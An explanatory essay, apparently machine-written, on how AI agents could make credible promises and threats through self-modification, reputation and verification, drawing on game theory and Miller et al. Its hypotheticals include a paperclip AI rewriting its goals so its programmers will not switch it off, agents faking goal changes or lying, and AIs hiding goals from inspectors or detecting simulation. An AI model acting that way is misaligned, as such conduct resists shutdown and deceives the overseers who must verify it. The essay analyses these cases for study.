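# How Advanced AI Agents Could Bind Themselves to Agreements: Self-Modification, Monitoring and Enforcement

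## What makes a promise or a threat binding?

A commitment is an arrangement that fixes, or makes much more likely, what an agent will do later, even if it would then prefer otherwise. Examples include a contract with a penalty clause and a deposit that a buyer loses by backing out. People, firms and states need commitments because many worthwhile deals require one side to act first and rely on the other to follow. AI systems that bargain for themselves or their owners will face the same problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives an example from traffic: a car might make room for another that wants to cross several lanes, but only if the second car commits to moving along and not staying in front of it. Deals between superintelligent systems could concern resources, weapons or territory, and there might be no court able to enforce them.

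AI systems may also be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. Something like reading and rewriting an agent's intentions is at least conceivable with software, but nobody can do it with a human brain. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers multipolar worlds, where several powerful agents exist and none dominates. She argues that if AI systems could commit much better than humans do, they might avoid the arms races and lost trade common in human diplomacy. But they would also find it easier to make threats work.

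A commitment changes nothing for the other side unless they know about it. A promise or threat is credible when others have good reason to expect that the agent will carry it out. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses "credible" in the same way. Leskelä uses a broader term, "commitment ability", for an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. On that definition, an agent that truthfully shows it will cheat one time in five has high commitment ability, although it has bound itself to very little. She calls the binding devices "commitment mechanisms" and gives the example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel.

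Credibility is different from sincerity. A sincere promiser intends, while speaking, to do as it says, but that intention may not last until the moment of acting, when it already has the benefit and only the burden of performing remains. An insincere promiser can still be credible if a court will enforce the promise. Reputation differs from both. It is what others infer from an agent's past conduct, and it supports a promise only while the agent has something to lose by damaging it.

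A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants. An agent's preferences can fit such a ranking without the agent storing the numbers, and Leskelä doubts that systems built by current training methods will contain their goals in such a compact form.

### A game of trust

Suppose A can refuse to deal with B, which gives each a payoff of 2. A can also trust B, for instance by handing over resources for a joint project in return for B's promise to share the proceeds. B then keeps or breaks the promise. The two play once, and both know all the payoffs.

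| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 2 | 2 |
| A trusts, B keeps its promise | 4 | 4 |
| A trusts, B breaks its promise | 0 | 6 |

A can decide what to do by first working out what B would do if trusted. B would choose between 4 and 6, and take 6. A is therefore choosing between 2 from refusing and 0 from trusting, so A refuses. Both end with 2 although both could have had 4, and B's promise makes no difference, even if B is sincere. Game theorists call the resulting pair of plans a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points the players never do reach. A plan by B to keep its word if trusted does not meet this condition, because B would get more by breaking it.

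Now suppose B incurs a penalty *c* for breaking the promise. B gets 6 − *c* from breaking it and 4 from keeping it, so B keeps it whenever *c* is greater than 2. If the penalty is 3, breaking the promise yields 3. A foresees that B will keep the promise and trusts B, so each gets 4. Although the penalty applies only to B, B never incurs it and ends up 2 better off than without it.

A doesn't need to be certain that B will keep the promise. If A thinks B will keep it with probability *p*, trusting is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than 2 when *p* is above one half. The probability A needs rises with the damage a breach would do. If betrayal left A with −6 instead of 0, A would need a probability above 0.8. A promise that would be good enough in commerce may therefore be worth nothing between parties that could destroy each other.

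The penalty for breaking a promise can come from B's own goals or from outside, and the arithmetic is the same either way. If B's utility function scores outcomes 3 lower when B breaks a promise, B keeps its word even when nobody is watching. But A has to check B's goals, and it is unclear why B would adopt such goals in the first place. An outside penalty could be a fine, a lost deposit or an attack by a third party. B's goals can then stay as they were, but somebody has to notice the breach and be able to punish it.

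People already seem to have some inner means of binding themselves. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Backward reasoning implies that the second player should accept almost any offer. The Effective Altruism Foundation cites the well-known finding that people typically reject unfair ones, which amounts to carrying out a threat at their own expense. It adds that AI systems lack the evolved signs, such as visible anger, that humans use to show they mean it, though systems trained among other agents might pick up similar habits.

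Outside penalties have been easier to study in the laboratory. Bohnet (2007) had people play an anonymous one-shot trust game and versions with communication, punishment or repetition. When betrayal had worse consequences, players were more willing to trust and to be trustworthy, but they showed less trust for its own sake. It is unknown whether artificial agents would show a similar decline.

### Why fewer options can be better

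Threats have the same structure as promises. Once the target refuses to give in, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and could no longer achieve anything, so the threatener has reason to do nothing. A target who foresees this won't take the threat seriously in the first place. Unlike a promise, though, a threat doesn't have to be carried out if it succeeds.

Work on this subject still starts from Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him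 $22,000, so he would walk away. The bet makes his claim true by making any higher price worse for him than not buying. If the seller sees the bet and is not too angry to sell, he has to accept $16,000.

Schelling recognized that this kind of commitment is fragile. The seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so a commitment made to an outsider holds only as long as the outsider is hard to reach or has its own reasons never to renegotiate. The seller may also have committed first to accepting no less than $19,000. If both sides have committed to incompatible prices, there is no sale, and this risk grows as the parties become better able to commit themselves.

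In the house example, the buyer uses commitment to take a larger share from the seller, whereas in the trust game commitment makes both sides better off. Schelling illustrates the second case with two privileges of corporations that law textbooks list, the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to believe its promises. The right to be sued plays the same role as B's cost *c* in the trust game. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him, but who may find no way to make the oath binding.

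The terms of a promise must refer to something the other side can see. Schelling notes that a man who buys a vote in a secret ballot may have to pay according to who wins, because he cannot observe how the voter voted. He also remarks that there is "no simple, universal way" for persons or nations to commit themselves, only many methods that are ambiguous or occasionally available. AI might differ most from people and nations in this respect. Among the properties Leskelä looks for in a commitment method is general programmability, meaning that the method suits a wide range of contracts and does not depend on lucky circumstances such as geography or family ties.

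### What repeated dealing can support

People mostly keep their word without lawsuits because they expect to meet again. Suppose A and B play the trust game repeatedly, and A trusts B until B first breaches that trust, then never again. B's discount factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of utility in the next round. It reflects both B's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

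If B always keeps its word, it gets 4 in every round, worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. If B breaks its word, it gets 6 once and 2 in every later round, worth 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping its word is worth at least as much as breaking it when δ is at least one half. In general, the threshold is the gain from one breach (here 6 − 4) divided by the gap between the breach payoff and the payoff when A refuses (6 − 2). A patient B whose dealings with A are likely to continue will therefore keep its word without any outside penalty or change to its goals.

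Schelling argued that the value of future agreements must outweigh the momentary gain from cheating. Where it does not, he suggested that the parties divide the agreement into small steps. Two parties who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, provided the other does, can split the sum into many small payments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. Reputation gives B a further reason to keep a promise to A, since breaking it may lose B business with everyone else. But others must be able to learn what B promised and what B did. Charness and colleagues (2011) observe that repeated and non-anonymous dealing fairly describes small societies, and that the mechanism is likely to break down in larger ones. One partial remedy is to attach the reputation to something that outlasts individuals, such as a firm, an idea economists associate with Kreps's *Corporate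 Culture and Economic Theory* (1990).

The arrangement must have no known last round. If both parties know which round is the last, B will cheat in it, so A will refuse in it. The round before it then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

It also fails when the stakes jump. A fairly patient B, with a discount factor of 0.9, loses 2 in every future round if it loses A's trust, which is equivalent to losing 18 today. A breach in an ordinary round gains it only 2, so B keeps its word. But if every payoff in a single deal is multiplied by ten, a breach gains 20, and B breaks its word. B's long record of honesty in small deals gives A little evidence of how B will act in a large one, since a B that had planned the betrayal from the beginning would have built up the same record.

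The worst case is a breach that removes the victim. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Repeated interaction doesn't help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. In the trust game, suppose that a breach eliminates A and leaves B with 6 in every round from then on. That beats 4 in every round at any discount factor, so B gains by breaching however patient it is. Agents that might one day be able to disable a rival in a single move are in this position, so reputation is a weak foundation for agreements between them.

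### When no power stands above the parties

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, in the seventeenth century, that the missing penalty for breaking a promise has to come from outside the parties. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform after, he wrote, because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition". Without a government, any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void, and the first performer betrays himself to his enemy. The covenant holds if a common power can compel both sides to perform. Hobbes's first performer is A, and his sovereign supplies the penalty *c*. Hobbes thought promises have force only because people fear what follows a breach. That is too strong as a general claim, since repeated dealing can also give people a reason to keep their promises, but it fits the gunslingers, who could keep the peace if they had an effective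 sheriff.

Hobbes noticed that kings have no sheriff either, and he compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Modern theorists of international relations have made the point more precise. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that one reason they fail to reach it is that they may be unable to bind themselves to it, especially when power is shifting. A rising state would like to promise its declining rival that it will make no new demands once it is strong. But both know that it will then have no reason to keep the promise, so the rival may do better to attack while it still can. In Fearon's model, the declining state may attack even if it does not fear a later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the other state is stronger.

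Fearon assumes that the two states understand each other completely, including each other's motives. The bargain still fails, solely because of the rising state's future interests, so a device that only revealed intentions would not help them.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several apparently different causes of war share this mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would preserve. In a simple case with two very patient states, war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, and one state's chance of victory will soon grow by Δ. The declining state prefers to fight now if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. A rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a tenth of the value, but no rise is large enough if war would destroy half.

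The historical evidence is suggestive but does not isolate the mechanism. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not guarantee that it would show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk one. He also says a rising state can sometimes avoid this problem by giving away part of its new strength. He thinks the old European practice of "compensation" did this, since a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

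*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes that they face a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. A lead in superintelligence could be the kind of large and rapid shift that Powell's condition describes. The other half of the condition makes war less likely between states with nuclear weapons, since it could destroy far more than a tenth of what they are fighting over.

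## Why would an AI change its own goals in order to be trusted?

In the trust game, B keeps its promise without any outside penalty if its own goals count a broken promise as a loss of 3. But agents usually have good reason not to change their goals. Suppose an AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and is considering whether to want thumbtacks instead. It can judge the switch only by how many paperclips would result. An AI that wanted thumbtacks would make few paperclips, so it keeps its current goal.

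Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's motive to preserve its final goals, the ends it values for their own sake. He thinks almost any intelligent agent would have this motive, just as it would want resources, because both help with nearly any goal. In one sense he considers it more basic than survival, since a software agent can copy itself and need not care about any particular copy as long as something keeps pursuing its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still lists goal preservation among the motives that writers commonly expect of advanced AI.

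Some philosophers reject the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can drop a goal without ever failing to pursue a goal it has, because the goal is no longer its own once dropped. A critic on LessWrong replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational when she makes that choice, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

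Another commenter in the discussion writes the difference in symbols. Let Vₜ(sₜ) be the value an agent at time t places on the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) ranks all future states by its current values, so it resists changes to those values. If it instead maximizes the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), it ranks each future state by the values it will have then. The commenter points out that such an agent would want to switch at once to goals that are very easy to achieve.

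This dispute matters for trust because A needs B's new goal of keeping promises to last. If B could drop that goal as casually as it dropped its old one, A would have gained nothing. Changing goals to win trust therefore works best for an agent that normally protects its goals but has a special reason to replace them.

### Goals that others can see

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early version of the argument that AIs will try to protect their goals, and listed three exceptions. Two involve unusual agents, one whose goals are about its own goals and one that could save a lot of memory by deleting part of its utility function. The third applies when an opponent can observe what the agent wants. The agent might change its utility function to value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm the agent itself, and then reveal the change. The opponent may decide not to attack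 if it believes the change is real. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation.

If others can read an agent's utility function, it affects their actions as well as the agent's own. The paperclip argument leaves out the effect on others, but the agent may gain more from that effect than it loses by pursuing its old goals less single-mindedly. Omohundro's example is a threat, and Bostrom applies the same reasoning to promises. An agent that misses good deals because nobody trusts it to do its part might make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify that it has.

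Other parties may also demand a change outright. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A system defeated in war might accept changes that preserve some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction, and a criminal system might accept law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid imprisonment.

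### The old goals decide

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give the fullest treatment of this subject in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They challenge one reading of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They accept that almost any such pair is compatible in some environment, but deny that it is compatible in every environment. A more intelligent agent will better understand which goals would make others treat it well, so among powerful neighbours its goals will come to depend partly on its intelligence.

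They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better with the change, as measured by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will deal with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition determines whether the agent changes its goals, and it will usually hold only if the other two do. If U₁ is the old function and U₂ the new one, the agent changes when the expected value of U₁ is higher with the change than without it. The expected value of U₂ doesn't affect the decision. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would fail the second condition and would probably keep its goals. Even so, it might expect to meet equals elsewhere in the universe one day, and might treat life on Earth well because of what that would signal to them.

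Miller and colleagues argue that the beneficial behaviour includes the act of changing from U₁ to U₂. This is their reply to the objection that the rule can seem contradictory, because if the behaviour that is best under U₂ also produces better results by the standard of U₁, the agent could apparently behave that way and keep U₁. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless your utility function changes. Changing only your behaviour wouldn't satisfy him, because he would still see your old goals on the scanner.

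Their main illustration is a story about a paperclip-making AI whose programmers may switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably realize this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI has a 30% chance of surviving if it keeps its goals, and would make 100 paperclips if it survived. It can expect to make 30 on average. If changing its goals halves its output to 50 but raises its chance of survival to 90%, it can expect to make 45. It should therefore change its goals, even if paperclips are all it cares about when it decides.

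The trust game works the same way. B raises its payoff from 2 to 4 by visibly adding the penalty for promise-breaking. By its old goals, B would still prefer the 6 it could get by breaking its promise, but an A that could foresee the breach would not have trusted B in the first place.

If A can't see B's goals perfectly, B has less reason to change them. Suppose A trusts a changed B with probability *q* and mistakenly trusts an unchanged B with probability *r*. B's expected payoff is 2 + 2*q* if it changes and 2 + 4*r* if it doesn't, because an unchanged B gets 6 whenever A is fooled. B therefore gains from changing only if *q* is more than twice *r*. If A would trust an unchanged B half the time anyway, B has no reason to change. B would do even better if it could fake the change.

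Some changes that pass the test have nothing to do with promises. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies might visibly change itself to hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and so increase the total number of paperclips, which was its only original goal.

### Why an agent's record counts for less

An agent that deals with others repeatedly may keep its word to protect its reputation, which reduces its need to change its goals. But Miller and colleagues argue that the ability to change goals also makes reputation less reliable. An AI that has publicly broken a promise could then rewrite its utility function and regain everyone's trust. It therefore loses less by breaking a promise, and others have less reason to rely on its fear of losing its reputation.

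The repeated trust game shows how large this effect can be. At a discount factor of 0.9, the permanent loss of A's trust was enough to keep B honest. Suppose instead that B can regain A's trust by changing its goals, after only one round in which A refuses to deal. B then loses 2 × 0.9, or 1.8, from the breach, which is less than the 2 it gains. With only one missed round, B comes out ahead at any discount factor below 1. If A refuses to deal for two rounds, B's loss at a discount factor of 0.9 rises to 3.42, and B keeps its word.

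A might announce that it will never take back a reformed cheat. But once B has reformed, A loses 2 in every round that it refuses to deal with B, so the announcement is itself a threat that A would prefer not to carry out. A would be safer insisting that B change its goals before they begin.

That insistence puts pressure even on agents that were already honest. Miller and colleagues compare the situation to having a spell that forces you to tell the truth. You could cast it before a first date, a criminal trial or a business negotiation by giving something up, and everyone would know that it works. Once such a spell exists, people who don't cast it seem less honest than they would have if nobody could. Others would likewise take an AI's failure to make itself honest as evidence that it is dishonest.

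Suppose that 60 out of 100 agents would keep a promise without changing their goals and 40 would not. In the trust game, A trusts an agent only if the probability that it will keep its promise is above one half, so A would trust an agent drawn at random. Now suppose that agents become able to change their goals and 30 of the honest ones do. Only 30 of the 70 unchanged agents, or 43%, are honest, so A no longer trusts any of them. They can then regain A's trust only by changing too.

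How much others should infer from a refusal depends on how easy and safe they believe the change is. An honest agent might decline because it fears a botched edit to its own program, or because it needs to keep secrets.

### Why an agent might not want to be completely honest

Miller and colleagues think an AI would probably avoid goals that made it honest in every situation. Lying is useful when nobody suspects it, and an agent can benefit from being able to lie even when everyone knows that it can.

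In their example, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI will find out which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the surrounding fields. They give no payoffs, but suppose the AI gets 10 if the attacker leaves the castle alone, 7 if it raids the fields and 0 if it destroys the castle.

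| What the attacker knows about the AI | Strong castle | Weak castle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot lie | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| It can lie | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong when it is, since this guarantees the best result. If the castle is weak, the AI can admit this or stay silent. But the attacker knows the AI would have announced a strong castle, so it infers from silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. If the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its statements, remains unsure and always raids.

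This result depends on the payoffs. If raids were more destructive and left the AI with only 4, the honest AI would do better, averaging 5. The underlying problem is that an agent that cannot lie often cannot keep a secret either, which economists call unraveling. A narrower change to its goals would avoid this. If the AI also bound itself never to discuss the castle's strength, even when the news was good, its silence would reveal nothing and it would get 7. An agent that wants to be trusted therefore has reason to adopt a goal of keeping particular promises rather than a general inability to deceive.

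The same technique could make an agent's extortionate demands credible, or make the agent immune to blackmail.

### A series of changes that reverses the original goal

The rule protects an agent's original goals only at the first change, because the agent then judges the next change by its new utility function. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and bind themselves to it by both adopting a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

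Suppose war would leave the universe with 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave it with no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. War is worth 40 by the half-and-half function and giving in is worth 50, so both allies give in. The former paperclip maximizer now wants as few paperclips as possible. It has gone from 40 paperclips to the worst possible result by its original standard, although it made each change voluntarily and each was an improvement by the standard it had at the time.

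As a safeguard, they propose that when the AI first changes from U₁ to U₂, it should include in U₂ a very large penalty for any later change that would be worse by the standard of U₁. If it does this every time, it will only make changes that are better by the standard of all its past utility functions. In the example, the former paperclip maximizer would compare no paperclips with 40 and refuse the third AI's demand, even if that meant war.

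This safeguard can make the AI harder to trust. The AI writes it to serve its original goal, so it may also want to stop its future self from adding restrictions that would interfere with that goal. Blocking those restrictions could make the new goals easier to undo. Miller and colleagues point out that a thumbtack maximizer has little reason to trust a partner that has just started to value thumbtacks if the partner's next change could easily erase that value.

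A strict veto for every past function would reassure the thumbtack maximizer, because the half-and-half function would have a veto too. But the vetoes accumulate, so after five changes an agent could accept a sixth only if it was an improvement by six standards. An agent that had already bound itself many times would struggle to make new agreements of this kind, however valuable.

### Whether competition would wear goals away

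Even with the safeguard, an agent's original goal could shrink to a small part of what it wants. Miller and colleagues consider a population of AIs that are randomly paired every day to play a game in which both benefit from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The pair can cooperate reliably only if they show, through their utility functions, that each intends to cooperate if the other does. Let *p* be the share of an AI's utility function devoted to influencing other agents in this way, leaving 1 − *p* for everything else it cares about. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, and many AIs barely have enough to survive, each has to raise *p* to keep up with the rest, and *p* approaches 1.

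They compare this to perfect competition between firms, which eliminates profit in the long run. Their paperclip maximizer ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of the weight in its utility function, but it controls so much of the universe that it still makes an enormous number of them. The surviving AIs might converge on nearly the same utility function, though there might be no single best one. Aggressive agents do well among passive ones and badly among each other, so a mixture could persist.

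The argument relies on four assumptions: many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive, being slightly less competitive than nearby rivals is fatal, all of them have the same technology, and they do not coordinate to reduce the competition. The January preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), said that AIs in such an environment will abandon almost all of their original goals. The published version says this will happen "under certain plausible conditions", and that convergence on one utility function is only a possibility.

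The assumption that a slight disadvantage is fatal looks the weakest. An agent with large reserves, or with defences that take fewer resources to build than the weapons needed to overcome them, could survive for a very long time while being less competitive than its neighbours. A world with three or four powerful AIs would not fit the assumption of many competitors. The assumption of equal technology is plausible only in the distant future, if scientific knowledge has a limit that everyone eventually reaches. Until then, as Miller and colleagues accept, an AI with better technology could keep goals that slow it down and still survive.

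They are unsure whether the AIs would fail to coordinate. Every AI would prefer a binding limit on *p*, since each could then keep more of its original goals without falling behind, but each would also be tempted to secretly exceed it. Such cheating is easier to catch because a change to an AI's goals has to be visible to win anyone over, though an AI might show its new goals only to the neighbour it wanted to impress. If the AIs began to converge on shared values, cooperation would become easier, and the assumption that they do not coordinate would be less likely to hold.

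Miller and colleagues also assume that a higher *p* always brings in more resources. They argue that people would prefer an ally who gives 51% of her weight to not betraying friends over one who gives 50%. The trust game suggests that this isn't always true, because B's penalty only has to exceed 2, and A trusts B just as much with a penalty of 3 as with one of 300. Larger penalties help only when the temptation might be larger than expected. B also never incurs the penalty as long as it keeps its promises, so a large weight on promise-keeping need not take much away from its other goals. Those goals would erode much more if the AIs had to compete by giving ever more weight to their partners' interests.

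### Human and philosophical precedents

The idea that people can benefit from wanting something other than their own advantage long predates work on AI. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and anger solve commitment problems. He imagined a man who owns a $200 briefcase and would lose $300 in earnings by going to court over its theft. A thief who knows the man cares only about money can safely steal the briefcase, but will leave it alone if the man is known to have a temper. A tendency to feel guilt similarly helps people make credible promises, because others seek out partners who would feel bad about cheating them.

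Frank thought this works because emotions are hard, though not impossible, to fake. In his model, honest people and cheats coexist because checking for honesty takes effort and is not worthwhile when cheats are rare. Humans mostly acquire these emotions through evolution and upbringing, but an AI that could edit its goals could choose such a disposition for a particular deal.

Derek Parfit discussed a deliberate change of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that he no longer responds to threats, and the robber can see that threatening him is now useless. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". The man has good reason, by his earlier standards, to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

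In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued, contrary to Parfit, that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. He contrasted a straightforward maximizer, who always does what is best for itself at the time, with a constrained maximizer, who keeps fair agreements with people it expects to keep theirs. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but can still be wrong. If they judge well enough, constrained maximizers do better, because others are more willing to make deals with them. As with *q* and *r* in the trust game, the result depends on how much more often others trust constrained maximizers than straightforward ones.

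Their disagreement suggests two ways to build B, though it does not affect the payoffs in the trust game. B could resemble Parfit's man, who is changed so that he no longer responds to threats as he did before, or Gauthier's constrained maximizer, which can still want exactly the same things and differs only in how it chooses.

### Agents that choose whole policies

An AI built on Gauthier's model might not need to change its goals. Most of the reasoning so far assumes that B decides afresh at each point, but B could instead choose a policy for the whole game and stick to it. Suppose A can predict B's policy. If B's policy is to break the promise, A refuses and B gets 2. If B's policy is to keep it, B gets 4. B therefore chooses the policy of keeping the promise and follows it, without changing its utility function.

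Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is one attempt to make this kind of reasoning precise. Under this theory, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Miller and colleagues say that the choice of decision theory is likely to matter in some of their cases, but they do not examine the question. Bostrom considers an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do. He says it might adopt altruistic goals towards them, but it might achieve the same result by choosing at every moment to act as if it had those goals.

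If advanced AIs reason like this, much of the case for changing goals disappears, but A still has to find out how B reasons, and B's honesty would depend on how well A can do that. Suppose A correctly predicts B's policy with probability *a*, and trusts B when it predicts that B will keep its word. A policy of keeping the promise is then worth 2 + 2*a* to B, and a policy of breaking it is worth 6 − 4*a*. Keeping it is better only when *a* is above two thirds. If *a* is lower, a B that chooses by policy will cheat.

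If B has added a penalty of 3 for breaking its word to its utility function, it will keep its word once A trusts it, even if A predicts poorly. To rely on this, A has to verify B's goals and be confident that they will last. If B instead chooses by policy, A has to verify how B makes decisions and what B believes about A's ability to predict it. A cannot take B's word for any of this, because an AI that decides afresh at every step would gain by claiming to choose by policy.

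## How could another party check that the change is real?

By its old goals, B does best if A believes B has changed when it hasn't, because B can then break its promise and get 6 instead of 4. Miller and colleagues expect others to realize this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Changing goals to win trust therefore works only if A can verify the change.

### How sure A has to be

In the original trust game, A should trust B only if A is more than 50% sure that the change is real. Suppose instead that A's payoff from being betrayed is −20 rather than 0. If *p* is the probability that the change is real, A's expected payoff from trusting is 4*p* − 20(1 − *p*). This exceeds 2, the payoff from not trusting, only when *p* is above 11/12, or about 92%.

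Suppose that 200 agents claim to have changed and half of them are telling the truth. A has a test that 95 of the 100 genuine agents pass. To keep the ratio of genuine agents to fakes among those that pass at 11 to 1, A can let through at most 95 ÷ 11 fakes, or about 8.6% of them. In the original game, A could use any test that fakes pass less often than genuine agents do.

The limit tightens as the stakes rise and as genuine changes become rarer:

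| A's payoff if betrayed | How sure A must be | Highest pass rate for fakes if half the claims are true | The same if one claim in ten is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 10.6% |
| −20 | 91.7% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| −200 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

A could combine several weak tests. Two tests that each pass 95% of genuine agents and 28% of fakes would together pass about 90% and 8%, which is just good enough when betrayal leaves A with −20 and half the claims are true. This assumes that the tests fail independently, but an agent that can hide its goals from one inspector may well be able to hide them from the next.

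A test also affects how many agents try to cheat. B's best choice is to really change if that makes it more than twice as likely to be trusted as faking would. If A trusts whoever passes and 95% of genuine agents pass, this holds as long as fewer than 47.5% of fakes pass. A fairly poor test could therefore make most claims true. But if A then came to expect honesty and stopped testing, B would have reason to fake the change.

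### When checking costs something

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes what happens when one party can pay to find out what the other will do. In its example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the company cooperates, the two split a profit of $50,000. The company could instead instruct the AI to take the whole $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and see whether it would take the money.

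The check makes a deal possible but doesn't eliminate cheating. In the equilibrium where the two do business, the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without checking. The $7,000 check is worth exactly what it costs, because it saves Alice from a 7% chance of losing $100,000. The company, too, is indifferent between its options, since cooperating earns a certain $25,000 and cheating offers a one-in-six chance of $150,000. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

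If the check were cheaper, the company would cheat less often, but Alice would check just as often, because her rate of checking depends on how tempted the company is to cheat. If the check cost $1,000, the company would cheat 1% of the time and Alice would still check five times out of six. If it cost more than $20,000, she would do better to keep her money in the bank. With a $7,000 check, there is also a bad equilibrium in which the company nearly always cheats and Alice, expecting this, walks away without checking.

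Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both sides better off in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the party being simulated. In other games it can harm both, for instance when they can cooperate only if the simulated party can keep something private.

The result also depends on what the check reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a robot that can choose its action at random. In its trust game, Alice and the robot's owner each get 20 if the robot cooperates, while betrayal gives Alice −100 and the owner 100. Suppose a simulation shows Alice the probability that the robot will betray her, but not what it will do this time. She gains on average from trusting it if that probability is below one in six. The owner can set the probability just below this threshold, which leaves her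 with an expected gain close to zero and smaller than the cost of the check.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell when Alice is simulating it or can't react. That assumption is already doubtful for current AI systems.

### Source code and neural networks

An agent's program would be the most direct evidence of its goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might show others its code. AIs that want to keep other details private could all submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. An AI could also rewrite itself to make its goals easier to read, and many AIs might come to favour goals that are simple to verify. Readable code would also let programs respond directly to each other's code.

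All this works best for an agent whose goals are written down in its program. Leskelä objects that AI has advanced mainly by training ever larger systems, and much less by working out the principles of intelligence, so superhuman systems could be as messy and opaque as human brains. They might find each other even harder to understand than humans do, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to cooperate, and AIs trained separately by different methods would have nothing comparable. She thinks people could be better than such AIs at making themselves credible.

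Leskelä also suggests that this might change if superhuman agents discover more compact designs for a mind and rebuild themselves to be readable, especially if being transparent got them better deals. Early systems would then be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities, and their successors would be good at it. Dividing a mind into modules might also help an inspector, but she doubts that the modules of a capable agent could be independent enough to judge one at a time. A module that looks trustworthy on its own could still be part of a dishonest plan.

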